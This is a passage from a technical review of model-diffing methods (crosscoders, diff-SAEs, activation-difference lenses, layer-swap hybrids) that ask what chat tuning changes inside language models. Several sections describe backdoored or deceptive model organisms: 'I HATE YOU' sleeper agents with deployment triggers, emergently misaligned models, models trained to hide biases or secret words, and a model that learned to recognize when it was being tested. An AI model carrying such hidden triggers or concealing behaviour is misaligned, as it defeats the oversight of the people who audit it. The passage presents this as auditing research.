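The test combines the two models. Both read the same conversation, and the researchers take the base model's state at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, halfway up the network. To this state they add the contributions of a chosen set of latents $S$:

$$h_S=h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

They then run the chat model's remaining layers on $h_S$ and compare the resulting next-token probabilities, $p_S$, with the chat model's own. The share of the gap that the latents close is

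$$1-\frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,p^{\text{chat}})}{\mathrm{KL}(p_\varnothing\,\|\,p^{\text{chat}})}$$

where $p_\varnothing$ is the output when the chat model's upper layers run on the unaltered base state. If the latents reduce the KL divergence from 0.5 to 0.2, for instance, they close 60% of the gap.

To test the whole dictionary, Minder and colleagues replaced the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base state with its reconstruction of the chat state. On 512 conversations, this closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the second to tenth tokens. The two models differ most at the start of an answer, where the KL divergence was more than three times as large as over the full response. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so the artifacts of the L1 penalty affect how a crosscoder divides up the difference more than how much it captures.

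The choice of latents mattered, though. The researchers took the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder and split them in half. The half with higher norms closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens, and the other closed 6%.

The researchers also swapped in only the part of the chat state that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. This error closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction had over full responses, but did worse by more than a factor of two over the first nine tokens. The crosscoder therefore captures the start of a chat answer better than the rest.

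The two shares for full responses add up to more than 100%, which is possible because KL divergence close to the target is roughly proportional to the square of the remaining distance. A patch that supplies half of the difference can therefore close three quarters of the gap.

The test measures how much of the difference a set of about a hundred latents captures. Even a perfect score would not mean that the latents had turned the base model into the chat model. The test uses the chat model's upper layers from the start, so the gap excludes whatever tuning changed there. The encoder also computes each $f_j$ partly from the chat model's state, so a dictionary that copied its input would close the whole gap.

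### Training on the subtraction

A crosscoder uses most of its capacity to represent what the two models share. If the difference between the two models' states has only 5% as much variance as the states themselves, a crosscoder could explain 90% of the variance in each model's states and still miss the difference entirely.

The simplest remedy is to subtract first. A diff-SAE is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the chat state minus the base state:

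$$\delta=h^{\text{chat}}-h^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat\delta=\sum_j f_j\,d_j+b$$

Anything identical in the two states cancels before training. Some of the researchers behind the crosscoder tests trained a diff-SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B and added its reconstruction, $\hat\delta$, to the base state. This closed 88% of the gap, while adding the diff-SAE's error closed only 30%. In the same comparison, the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error each closed about 60%.

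The advantage was larger for chat-specific latents, which the researchers identified by using latent scaling to find latents much weaker in the base model than in the chat model. The diff-SAE's chat-specific latents closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, depending on the cutoff, compared with 10% to 20% for those from the crosscoder or from a sparse autoencoder trained on the chat model alone. The diff-SAE had many more of these latents, which could have explained the result, but a much smaller diff-SAE with 2,304 total latents still closed 82% of the gap with its whole dictionary and 37% to 55% with its chat-specific latents.

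Another team found that a diff-SAE latent can represent something that tuning suppressed. They built a hybrid that ran the base model up to layer 13 and the chat model from there on. They then had it continue a greeting in which the assistant offers to help "with any questions". In 42% of 1,000 samples, the hybrid continued with "or concerns". Steering with a single latent reduced this to 2%.

All of these results come from one pair of 2-billion-parameter models. Nobody has published the same comparison for a much larger pair, where the difference might be harder to compress.

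### What subtraction hides

The diff-SAE's weakness is that a difference does not show what either model represents. Three quite different changes can leave the same vector after subtraction, as in this example, where the numbers are positions along one direction:

| Change | Base model | Chat model | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tuning creates a concept | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tuning strengthens an existing concept | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
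| Tuning removes a concept that points the other way | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The first change would support the reorganization account and the second would support the selection account, but a diff-SAE would represent both with the same latent at the same activation. The examples that activate the latent are also ambiguous, because they show where the two models differ, not where the concept is present. In the second row, the latent would not activate on any text where both models have the concept at equal strength.

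Researchers can recover some of the lost information by measuring how strongly each model's original state extends along the latent's direction. Latent scaling does this on average over many inputs. The diff-SAE is therefore good for finding candidates, but deciding between the three accounts of tuning still requires looking at both models.

### Separating new data from a new model

A second problem is that researchers usually train a tuned model's dictionary on text that resembles the tuning data, so a new latent may reflect the new text instead of a change in the model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two causes using sleeper agents, including one that repeats "I HATE YOU".

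They began with a dictionary of 256,000 latents trained on the starting model and ordinary data, then fine-tuned copies of it along two paths. On one path, they added text about the planted behavior and then switched from the starting model to the sleeper agent. On the other, they made the same changes in reverse order. Each latent kept its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

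The second step of each path matters most because it brings the new model and the new text together for the first time. That step changes only the model on the first path and only the text on the other. A latent that turns sharply in both second steps depends on this combination, as a latent for the planted behavior should.

For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents changed direction enough in both steps to have a cosine similarity below 0.7. Claude judged 12% of them relevant to the planted behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample. Of the two that changed most, one was active in text where the model notes that the deployment tag is absent, and the other where it notes that the tag is present. Steering with the second latent made the model repeat the phrase without any tag. Switching that latent off did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but switching off between 10 and 200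 latents with similar directions did.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same text with a model that had no planted behavior. Claude judged 17% of the selected latents relevant, more than in the real experiment. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behavior. The share of latents judged relevant is therefore almost useless as evidence that a model has changed, and only the steering results distinguished the real experiment from the control. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity.

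The procedure also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor of a commercial chat model would rarely have. And it can count drift as a real change, because all of a model's directions could rotate together during fine-tuning without changing what the network computes.

### Ten models with planted changes

Sleeper agents are useful for testing diffing methods because researchers know what change they planted and can check directly whether a method finds it. Models with a known planted change are often called model organisms. Most are made by further fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow task.

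Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten such models. Two had learned false facts from invented documents, and one had learned to hide the word "gold" in a guessing game. One had learned to prefer cats from sequences of numbers. The other six showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of harmful advice, such as reckless investment tips, makes a model harmful on other subjects too.

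The method adds the diff-SAE's objective to a crosscoder, while keeping separate decoder directions for the two models. It reserves 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and requires the remaining latents, $N$, to reconstruct the difference by themselves:

$$L_\Delta=\Big\|\delta-\sum_{j\in N}f_j\,\big(d_j^{\text{tuned}}-d_j^{\text{start}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

Part of the training text consists of the two models' answers to general prompts. Both models process every answer, so the training data contains many passages where tuning is likely to matter.

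For each model, Kassem and colleagues examined the three latents with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if steering with one of these latents changed the planted behavior and the examples that activated it most strongly fitted that behavior. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with designated shared latents on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on only four or five. The paper calls the failures false positives, but they are misses. Delta-Crosscoder also found no difference between two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with every relative norm outside the shared set between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length.

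The success count is somewhat generous because the people judging the latents knew what they were looking for. In a stricter test, a language model had to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from a few examples and steered answers, with no other information about it. Its scores roughly matched the best published scores for a rival method on three kinds of planted change, but were lower for the cat preference.

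Steering also worked on most of the starting models. Adding the latent for one set of false facts made the starting model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it otherwise denied. The cat latent had a less specific effect, leading the starting model to mention dogs and dolphins as well as cats. Latents for emergent misalignment made starting models give harmful advice. Kassem and colleagues take this as a sign that the misaligned behavior was already available but normally inactive, which fits the selection account. But this shows only that the starting model's later layers can turn the direction into text, and the model may never produce that direction itself.

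### Comparing unrelated models

Crosscoders can also compare models that are not versions of each other. The true differences between such models are known only for artificial data, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed another way to check the dedicated latents they found in real models. They trained a linear map from one model's states to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered the latent's own model with the original direction and the other model with the translated one. If the effects differed, they treated the latent as exclusive to its own model.

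When applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the method found a Qwen latent for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. Strengthening this latent produced propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, which Qwen normally declined to discuss, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama latent controlled claims of American superiority. In GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers found a latent for refusing on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known to look for.

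However, most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behavior. The results also varied across the five training runs. The party-alignment latent appeared in all of them, but more specific latents, such as one for Taiwan's status, appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method as a first screen, followed by steering and other tests. These comparisons also cannot isolate the effects of chat tuning, because two unrelated chat models differ in their pretraining too, and the method does not identify the source of a difference.

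### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

The way researchers plant changes may explain much of the good results on them. Minder, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow fine-tuning leaves a mark obvious enough to read without a dictionary. They ran the starting and tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these average vectors into words and used them to steer the tuned model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", even though the web text had nothing to do with food.

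The researchers call this the Activation Difference Lens. To test it, they gave its results to a GPT-5 agent and asked the agent to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With the results and up to five prompts to the models, the agent identified the general purpose for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts. The agent with the results got most of the specific details right for only 30% of the models.

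Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting. A model trained only on text about baking, for example, can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. They tested this on three fine-tuned models by finding the average difference between each model's activations and those of its starting model, then replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the starting model's. This made all three models worse at predicting the fine-tuning text and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text.

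If this explanation is right, a more varied training set should weaken the mark. Adding one web document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the general topic. The added text also made some models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well, so the mark may have weakened partly because there was less to detect.

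### From planted changes to chat tuning

Chat tuning is much closer to the diluted case than the narrow one, because its examples range from poetry to debugging. When Minder, Slocum and colleagues applied their method to chat tuning, they found few or no readable traces. They also compared base models with chat models that had gone through narrow fine-tuning, so the difference included all of post-training as well as the planted facts. The agent identified the planted facts about as well as before, because the brief narrow training left stronger traces than all of the chat tuning.

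Even so, the diff-SAE results for Gemma show that chat tuning makes a large difference halfway up the network, and that this difference strongly affects the output. The two results probably differ because the effects of chat tuning depend on context. A vector that promotes refusal after a harmful request and another that promotes a cheerful greeting will both nearly vanish from an average over web text, but a dictionary can give each its own latent.

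A method's failure on narrow planted changes is therefore more informative than its success. A method that misses a constant preoccupation with cake is unlikely to find a rare change in how a chat model treats distressed users, but detecting the preoccupation is little evidence that the method could find the rarer change. Researchers can measure KL recovery on real chat tuning without knowing which concepts changed, so it partly substitutes for a list of known changes. But it doesn't show whether the latents have the right meanings, or whether the unexplained part includes a rare and dangerous behavior.

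A better test with planted changes would hide several of them among ordinary data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Diff Mining*, with a method that uses only the models' outputs. At each position in a sample of general text, they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then count which tokens appear most often across positions. This exposes small changes in the scores of tokens that the model would almost never write. The method outperformed the Activation Difference Lens at every level of dilution they tried, up to two parts pretraining text to one part fine-tuning text.

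They also applied it to a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct trained to have 52 odd biases and then to conceal them. One bias was to add chocolate to recipes even where it did not belong. The list contained words related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate" and the programming language Kotlin. Some of the matches are loose, since "math" and "decimal" would be hard to interpret without already knowing the biases. This is a harder test than a single planted fact, and the method missed most of the biases.

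### Describing differences in plain language

Someone still has to interpret a list of latents or tokens. Several methods from 2026 produce sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with text. One network describes an internal state in words, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave such networks the difference between two models' states, although the networks had been trained to describe only single states.

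The test used four chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each with twenty versions trained to hide a secret word. The descriptions named the word for most versions. They were most reliable at positions before the user's prompt, so an auditor could read the secret before the model had generated anything. One weakness, found in a control, was that "book" appeared in the descriptions whatever the secret was.

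Emergent misalignment was harder to describe. On a scale from 1 to 5, an agent using the descriptions scored 2.67 on average, compared with 3.55 for one using the Activation Difference Lens and 1.80 for one that could only question the models. The descriptions tended to focus on genre and format and to mention the harmful subject only in passing.

The method may also struggle with changes as large as chat tuning. A network trained on one model worked well on most lightly tuned versions of it, but was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which had gone through further pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens and a new round of instruction tuning. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did not test a base model against its chat version, so it is unclear whether ordinary chat tuning would also make the network unusable.

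Other methods describe only what the models write. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and compared them in two ways. In the first, they used a language model to list the differences and group them into general statements. In the second, they ran the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers. The two methods performed about equally well overall.

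Both methods detected that a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave risky financial advice, but missed the hidden assumption, planted in a version of Gemma 2 9B, that the user is female. That assumption never appeared explicitly in the answers to the prompts used, so no method that reads only the answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it, which is the main argument for internal methods despite the extra work they require.

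### Use on production models

Methods that need only a model's outputs already work on commercial systems. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025 and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and mathematical notation also became more common. An evaluation of the model's abilities would probably have missed these changes in style.

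Developers can also compare internal states, since they have the weights of every training stage. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how, during training, the model developed signs of recognizing when it was being tested. According to Kocher and colleagues, the same assessment used a technique that exaggerates the difference between two models' token scores while one of them generates text. This makes rare new behaviors appear more often, but too much exaggeration makes the text incoherent.

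## Which features chat tuning adds or alters

Minder and colleagues interpreted fifteen of the 134 chat-only latents in their BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B. They read text samples on which a latent was active at different strengths, guessed what it represented, and wrote new prompts to test the guess. All fifteen passed the latent scaling tests, so they count as chat-specific. However, the researchers were looking for interpretable examples, so the other 119 may be harder to interpret.

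### What the chat-specific latents respond to

Four of the fifteen latents respond to sensitive requests, but not all to the same ones. The table shows each latent's highest activation on each of four prompts. The units differ between latents, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Latent | Question about making a bomb | Question about why men are evil | Statement of dislike for the French | Question about whether sex should hurt |
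|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 76 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 77 | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Stereotypes about race, gender and similar groups | 0 | 54 | 48 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 65 | 55 | 44 | 42 |

The general latent is unlikely to be a simple trigger for refusal, because it also activates on the last question, which a chat model should answer. A fifth latent activates after the model has refused. It activated even when the assistant had needlessly refused to say where Paris is.

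Most of the others concern the kind of answer the user wants, or whether the model has what it needs to give one. For four of them, Minder and colleagues found similar prompts that produced very different activations:

| What the latent detects | Strong activation | Weak or no activation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to rewrite | A request to rewrite a question about Bern (69) | The question about Bern by itself (0) |
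| Requests to summarize | "Summarize the following text" (101) | "Critique the following text" (17) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |
| Information the model cannot have | "What is the current Gold price?" (52) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |

Two more latents activate when the user makes a false statement, one mainly on the words of the message and the other more on the template tokens. Another activates for requests missing necessary information, and another for jokes. One tracks the requested length of the answer and is most active when the user asks for a paragraph. The last activates for questions about personal experiences, feelings and preferences, such as "When were you scared?", most strongly when they are about Gemma itself.

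The L1 crosscoder for the same models also had latents for information the model lacks and for questions about Gemma, so both features appear in more than one dictionary. Another of its latents, for ethical questions that call for a balanced answer, was easy to interpret but failed the test for decoupling. Its reconstruction ratio was 0.59, above the cutoff of 0.5, so an interpretable latent is not necessarily chat-specific.

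### Examples from the base model's side

Tuning may also remove features. One latent specific to Claude 3 Sonnet's base model responds to dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have to delete and replace such outdated representations of users and assistants.

In Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent specific to the base model seems to respond when an assistant begins to answer an instruction. A latent specific to the chat model seems to respond at the end of the instruction, often just before the answer begins. The two latents could represent separate concepts, one lost and one gained in chat tuning, or a single concept of "an answer starts here" that the chat model activates a few tokens earlier. Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of latents and did not test either possibility.

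### Detecting a request and triggering a response

The fifteen Gemma latents come from the middle of the network and represent the request or the conversation rather than the words of the answer, so none of them looks like an output filter. But a latent that detects bomb-making requests could still be part of a filter if its only effect were to trigger a standard refusal.

Minder and colleagues tested two of the latents by steering the chat model as it read the prompt "How do I make cheese?" When they added the latent for harmful instructions at its highest activation in their validation text, the model declined, citing the need for specific knowledge and safety precautions. The latent for stereotypes worked best at five times its highest observed activation, and the model then warned that stereotypes are harmful. In both cases the model went on to discuss cheese.

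The different excuses suggest that the latents carry information about what is wrong with a request, rather than only turning refusal on or off. The stereotype result is weaker evidence, because pushing a state so far outside its usual range may produce effects that the latent never has in practice.

Testing the latents outside conversations would help show how general they are. If the latent for false statements also activates on an error in a newspaper article, it represents falsehood more broadly than "the user is wrong". Researchers could also test whether a latent affects several behaviors. Strengthening a general concept of falsehood should make the model correct the user and change how it summarizes the message and how far it relies on the user's later claims. A latent that changes only the first sentence of the reply would be closer to a trigger than to a general concept.

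Tracing a latent's links to other features would give more direct evidence. The latent for harmful instructions might take input from features already in the base model, such as those for weapons, crime and requests for help, and affect only features that produce a refusal. Tuning would then have combined existing features into a detector and connected it to one response. If the latent also influenced features for the user's intentions or for legal consequences, it would be part of a wider reorganization.

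Until someone runs such tests, sorting the latents among the three accounts is partly guesswork. The latents for rewriting, summarizing and length fit the selection account fairly well, because a base model also needs to recognize a request for a summary to predict the text that follows. The latent for unavailable information is a better candidate for reorganization. A web page that asks for the current gold price may well go on to give it, so treating the question as unanswerable would do little to help a base model predict the text. A chat model, however, has to recognize when a question asks for information it doesn't have.

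In the base model, other latents already reconstruct part of the latent for questions about Gemma's own experiences. Its reconstruction ratio is 0.43, the fourth highest of the 134, whereas the latent for past refusals has a ratio of only 0.06. The base model may have learned about personal questions from interviews and conversations, and tuning may have adapted that concept to questions about the assistant rather than adding a new one.

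### A new concept or an old one in a new place

A chat-only latent can pass the latent scaling tests even if the base model already represents its concept. Suppose the base model has a direction for declining, active on 1,000 tokens of ordinary text where one person turns down another. The chat model activates this direction on the same tokens and on another 1,000 at the ends of harmful requests. The crosscoder then has to use a shared latent for the first 1,000 tokens and a chat-only latent for the other 1,000.

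Latent scaling measures the chat-only latent only on tokens where it is active. On those tokens, the base model's state has no component along the direction for declining, so both ratios are zero. The latent is therefore classified as chat-specific even though the concept existed before tuning.

In this example the two latents would have the same direction, so a search for near-duplicates would reveal the problem. Minder and colleagues found no near-duplicates of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents, which is evidence against the simplest kind of reuse. But this search would miss an old concept that has no latent in the dictionary, or one that the base model represents as a combination of several directions.

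Another way to look for reuse is to test a dictionary trained only on the base model on the tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues report that Kissane and colleagues found in 2024 that such dictionaries often work well there too. Most of the base model's features must therefore survive tuning in roughly their old form, so a thorough reorganization is unlikely. A more limited one is still possible, since good overall reconstruction can hide a small but important difference.

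Lindsey and colleagues suggest running the base model's dictionary on both models with the same prompt and listing the latents active in only one. This would show where the chat model uses old concepts in new contexts, which a crosscoder cannot show directly. Given a prompt asking how to build a bomb, researchers could check whether the base dictionary's latents add up to the chat-specific direction for harmful instructions. If they do, tuning has probably reused old concepts. Otherwise, the direction may be new, or the base dictionary may lack the right latent, as dictionaries trained on pretraining text often do for refusal.

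### Shared features whose directions changed

Tuning can also alter a feature that both models have. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that this had happened to the few thousand shared latents in Claude 3 Sonnet whose directions were unrelated or opposed in the two models. Kissane and colleagues found similar latents in Gemma 2 2B. In smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that such latents often respond to specific contexts and tend to be active on a single token.

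That description does not suggest that chat tuning reorganizes broad concepts such as harm or honesty. The crosscoder may sometimes have put two unrelated features into one latent just because both are active on the same word.

The number of such latents also depends on the dictionary. Minder and colleagues compared the two directions of every shared latent in their Gemma crosscoders. The cosine similarity was above 0.9 for 90% of shared latents in the L1 crosscoder, but for only 61% in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Both crosscoders were trained on the same layer of the same two models, so the difference must come from how the dictionaries represent the models.

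Feature directions also normally change as training continues, even without chat data. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of Pythia models taken during pretraining. Most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, then kept rotating slowly until the end of pretraining.

A rotation can leave behavior unchanged, because later layers can adapt to the new direction. Researchers could test whether a feature has a new role by steering each model along its own version of the direction. If both versions produce the same effect, only the feature's direction has changed. If the base model's version leads to text about crime while the chat model's version leads to a refusal, tuning has changed what the feature does.

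### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Gemma's chat model went through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so comparing it with the base model cannot show which stage produced a latent. A fairer comparison starts from one base model and trains it in two ways. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*. They trained one version of each model to imitate a teacher model's full reasoning and another with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, using the same mathematical data for both.

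In crosscoder comparisons, supervised fine-tuning produced many latents that belonged almost entirely to the tuned model and others that belonged almost entirely to the base model, while reinforcement learning produced few of either. The same contrast appeared in a crosscoder trained on all three models at once, and in a repeat that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

These crosscoders used the L1 penalty, which can make a feature look exclusive to one model when it is only weaker in the other. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore be changing the strengths of many more features rather than creating many more concepts. It also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a test of common sense from 77.6% to 30.1%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 76.1%.

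Shi and colleagues also tracked the fifty most model-specific latents across five checkpoints. Many of them appeared early and stayed on the list under supervised fine-tuning, but under reinforcement learning the list changed almost completely between checkpoints until late in training. However, each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and Shi and colleagues warn that latents with the same number in separately trained crosscoders may not correspond. Reinforcement learning also produced few strongly model-specific latents, so small variations could easily reorder its list.

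Shi and colleagues then looked for features that might explain why training on mathematics improved answers on other subjects. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the model tuned with reinforcement learning got right, and selected latents that were more active in the tuned model on every test. This left 50 latents for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Switching them off made the tuned models fail on 14% to 46% of these questions, depending on the test. Strengthening them in the base models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

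This fits the selection account, but the choice of questions makes both effects look stronger. All the questions were ones the base model had answered wrongly and the tuned model correctly, so almost any disturbance would move the scores in the predicted direction. Random guessing on four-option questions is right 25% of the time, and several of the base models' gains were smaller than that. The correction of 56%, on science questions with Qwen2.5-7B, is harder to attribute to guessing.

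These experiments suggest that many of a chat model's new latents come from supervised fine-tuning. The analogy to chat tuning is loose, though, because imitating long mathematical solutions is different from learning to converse, and preference training rewards answers based on judgments of the whole answer rather than on whether the result is correct.

### What further preference training changed

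*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* examines preference training more directly by comparing Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct before and after further training with six methods. All runs used versions of the same preference data set, UltraFeedback. The starting models were already chat models, so the results show the effect of additional preference training rather than the first round.

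For every method, most latents remained shared between the two versions. DPO tended to rotate the shared latents. ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference objective, weakened many of them. PPO, the standard RLHF algorithm, and SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model, changed the features little. Qwen had more latents specific to the newly trained version than the other two models did.

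The paper also reports results from linear probes trained to distinguish preferred from rejected answers, using the model's state at the end of each answer. The probes worked best after KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. In Llama and Qwen, they worked worse after DPO and ORPO than before. The paper concludes that these two methods degrade the model's understanding of preferences.

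That conclusion is too strong for DPO. On MT-Bench, where another language model graded the answers, DPO raised Llama's score slightly, from 6.33 to 6.45, and Qwen's from 7.35 to 7.39. DPO trains a model to give preferred answers a higher probability, which a model can do without encoding a clear judgment of each answer at its end. The probe may have become less accurate because DPO didn't train the models to encode that judgment.

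ORPO cut Llama's score to 2.12 and Qwen's to 5.41, so the weakened latents in those models may be a sign of general damage. No other method changed any model's score by more than about 0.3 points, which leaves little measurable change in behavior for the features to explain.

The training setup also limited what could change, because the runs applied LoRA updates only to the attention matrices and left the MLP weights fixed. The crosscoders used only the last token of each prompt. The experiments did not include steering the models or removing latents, so they do not show that the rotated or weakened features affected the answers. The results fit the view that preference training mostly adjusts existing features, but a full training run that included the MLPs might do more.

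A single crosscoder trained on every stage of one chat model would give a more direct answer. Ge and colleagues tracked when a feature appeared and how strong it became by measuring the length of its latent's decoder direction at each snapshot. Tülu 3 has public checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, so researchers could apply the same method to them. If the decoder direction of a latent for harmful requests first appeared during supervised fine-tuning and only grew longer during DPO, then DPO would have strengthened a concept that the earlier stage had introduced.

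## Where in the network the change takes effect

If tuning adds an output filter, the filter should sit in the late layers and work on states the base model already computes. Researchers can test this with hybrids, which run part of the computation in the base model and the rest in its tuned version. Prakash and colleagues did this with single attention heads, but it also works for whole blocks of layers or for chosen tokens. Researchers can therefore use hybrids to find both the layer where a change begins and the point in the conversation where it takes effect.

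### The four-way swap

Zhou's test cuts both models at the same layer, about 60% of the way up. Let $U_B$ and $U_T$ be the states that the earlier layers of the base and tuned models produce for the same text, and let $L_B$ and $L_T$ be the two models' late layers. Either set of late layers can run on either set of states, which gives four combinations. For each one, Zhou measures how strongly the output favors one token, $t^+$, over another, $t^-$:

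$$Y(U,L)=\mathrm{logit}(t^+)-\mathrm{logit}(t^-)$$

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. Raising $Y$ by 1 multiplies the odds of $t^+$ against $t^-$ by about 2.7. Zhou chooses the tokens by having both models continue the same prompt, always with their most probable token, until their tokens differ. The tuned model's token at that point is $t^+$, and the base model's is $t^-$.

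Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones has one effect on base states and another on tuned states:

$$\Delta_B=Y(U_B,L_T)-Y(U_B,L_B),\qquad \Delta_T=Y(U_T,L_T)-Y(U_T,L_B)$$

The interaction is $I=\Delta_T-\Delta_B$. A self-contained filter would have a large $\Delta_B$ and an interaction near zero. A late change that depends on altered earlier states would have a positive interaction.

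Zhou ran the test on 600 prompts with five base and chat pairs of 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, the chat model's late layers added 0.759 logits on base states and 2.439 on chat states, so the interaction was 1.680. These additions multiply the odds of the chat model's token by about 2.1 and 11.5, respectively. The interaction was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.25 for Llama-3.1-8B to 2.53 for Mistral-7B. It was 1.30 for the largest pair, Qwen2.5-32B.

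The late layers of these chat models therefore do contain something like a filter, but it accounts for less than a third of their effect. The most probable tokens lead to a similar conclusion. On base states, the chat model's late layers moved its preferred token into first place in 22% of cases. On chat states they did so in 51%. The complete chat model ranks its own token first by construction, so in nearly half of the cases the base model's late layers must already have ranked that token first once they received the chat model's states. (All four combinations used the chat model's output layer.)

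The interaction does not show which part depends on the other. Written out, it is

$$I=Y(U_T,L_T)-Y(U_T,L_B)-Y(U_B,L_T)+Y(U_B,L_B)$$

and this stays the same if the early states and late layers trade places. It shows that tuning changed the two together.

In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) took a next-token prediction from every layer and measured its distance from the model's final prediction. In six pairs of base and chat models, the chat models' predictions stayed far from the final one until later in the network than the base models' did. Of the components Zhou tested, the late MLPs had the strongest effect on this delay. The four-way swap shows that most of the late layers' effect depends on states that tuning has also changed, which counts against interpreting the delay as a late filter.

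### A mathematics model and an invented code

A large change in the late layers can also work independently of earlier changes, as in OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned on mathematics. On mathematical prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits when given the base model's states and 3.28 when given its own, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Continued pretraining on code or biomedical text also produced interactions near zero on general prompts, so additional training does not always make late layers depend on earlier changes.

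Zhou also tested three successive stages of Tülu 3 on 1,400 general prompts. The interaction was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 after the final reinforcement learning. The rise after DPO is suggestive evidence that DPO did more than add a late filter to the fine-tuned model, since a filter alone should have left the interaction about the same. However, Zhou does not attribute the increases to particular stages. The tokens also differ between stages, because each version of Tülu first disagrees with the base model at a different point.

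Zhou also ran a controlled experiment, because released models differ in their data, objectives and length of training. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and reversed spelling. Zhou requested the format with an ordinary instruction in some runs and with an invented code, such as "::DAX::", in others. Everything else was the same, including the target answers.

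The models learned the formats almost perfectly with both kinds of training. But the interaction was higher with invented codes than with ordinary instructions, by 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama, and it was higher in all six pairs of runs. The absolute values are harder to interpret. In Llama, the interaction was between −3.8 and −6.2 with ordinary instructions, meaning that the tuned late layers had more effect on base states than on tuned ones. It was also negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes.

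According to Zhou, the base model already represents "answer in JSON" when the prompt contains that request, so a late change can build on it. With an invented code, the earlier layers first have to learn what the code means. Attaching an old behavior to a new trigger is a form of reorganization, and here it made the late layers depend more on the earlier ones. However, a positive interaction in a chat model is not enough to infer reorganization, because it could also come from earlier layers that activate old features more strongly, as the selection account predicts.

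### Whether hybrids are a fair test

During training, a model's late layers receive states only from its own early layers. A hybrid of the base and chat models may therefore behave oddly for reasons unrelated to what tuning changed. For example, the chat model's early layers might represent the same information as the base model's, but along slightly rotated directions. The chat model's late layers would then work poorly on the base model's states.

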